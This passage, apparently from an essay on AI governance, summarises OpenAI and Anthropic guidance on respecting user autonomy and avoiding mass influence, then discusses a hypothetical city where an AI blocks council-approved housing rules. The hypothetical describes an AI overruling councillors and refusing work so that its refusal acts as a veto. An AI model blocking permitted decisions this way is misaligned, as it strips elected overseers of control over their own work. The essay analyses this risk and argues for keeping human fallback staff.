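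In the late 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI says a model should briefly point out when a request seems to conflict with a person's longer-term goals, and then respect the person's decision. The model should not adopt aims of its own, such as enforcing the law or morality. OpenAI also says it will not allow its models to be used to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

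Both companies also address people's ability to reason for themselves. Anthropic asks Claude to help people think well by their own standards and to avoid encouraging dependence that they would not endorse on reflection. It says Claude should take care because it talks to so many people that a slight push in one direction could have a large effect across a society. OpenAI asks its models to present different perspectives fairly and not to steer people towards an agenda.

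These rules might not protect the council in the housing example, because they mainly concern a model that defies the people it works for. If the city's finance department had set up the AI to block costly rules, the AI would be following its instructions when it overruled the councillors. Whether the council could lift the block would depend on how the city had written those instructions and its procedures.

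An AI's refusal works as a veto if the city has no clerks left to do the work, even if the refusal follows the rules perfectly. Other cities using the same model could lose the same rule at the same time, and a rival company's model might refuse for similar reasons. Staff who can still run the payments by hand would protect a council against this better than a developer's promise about how its model will object.
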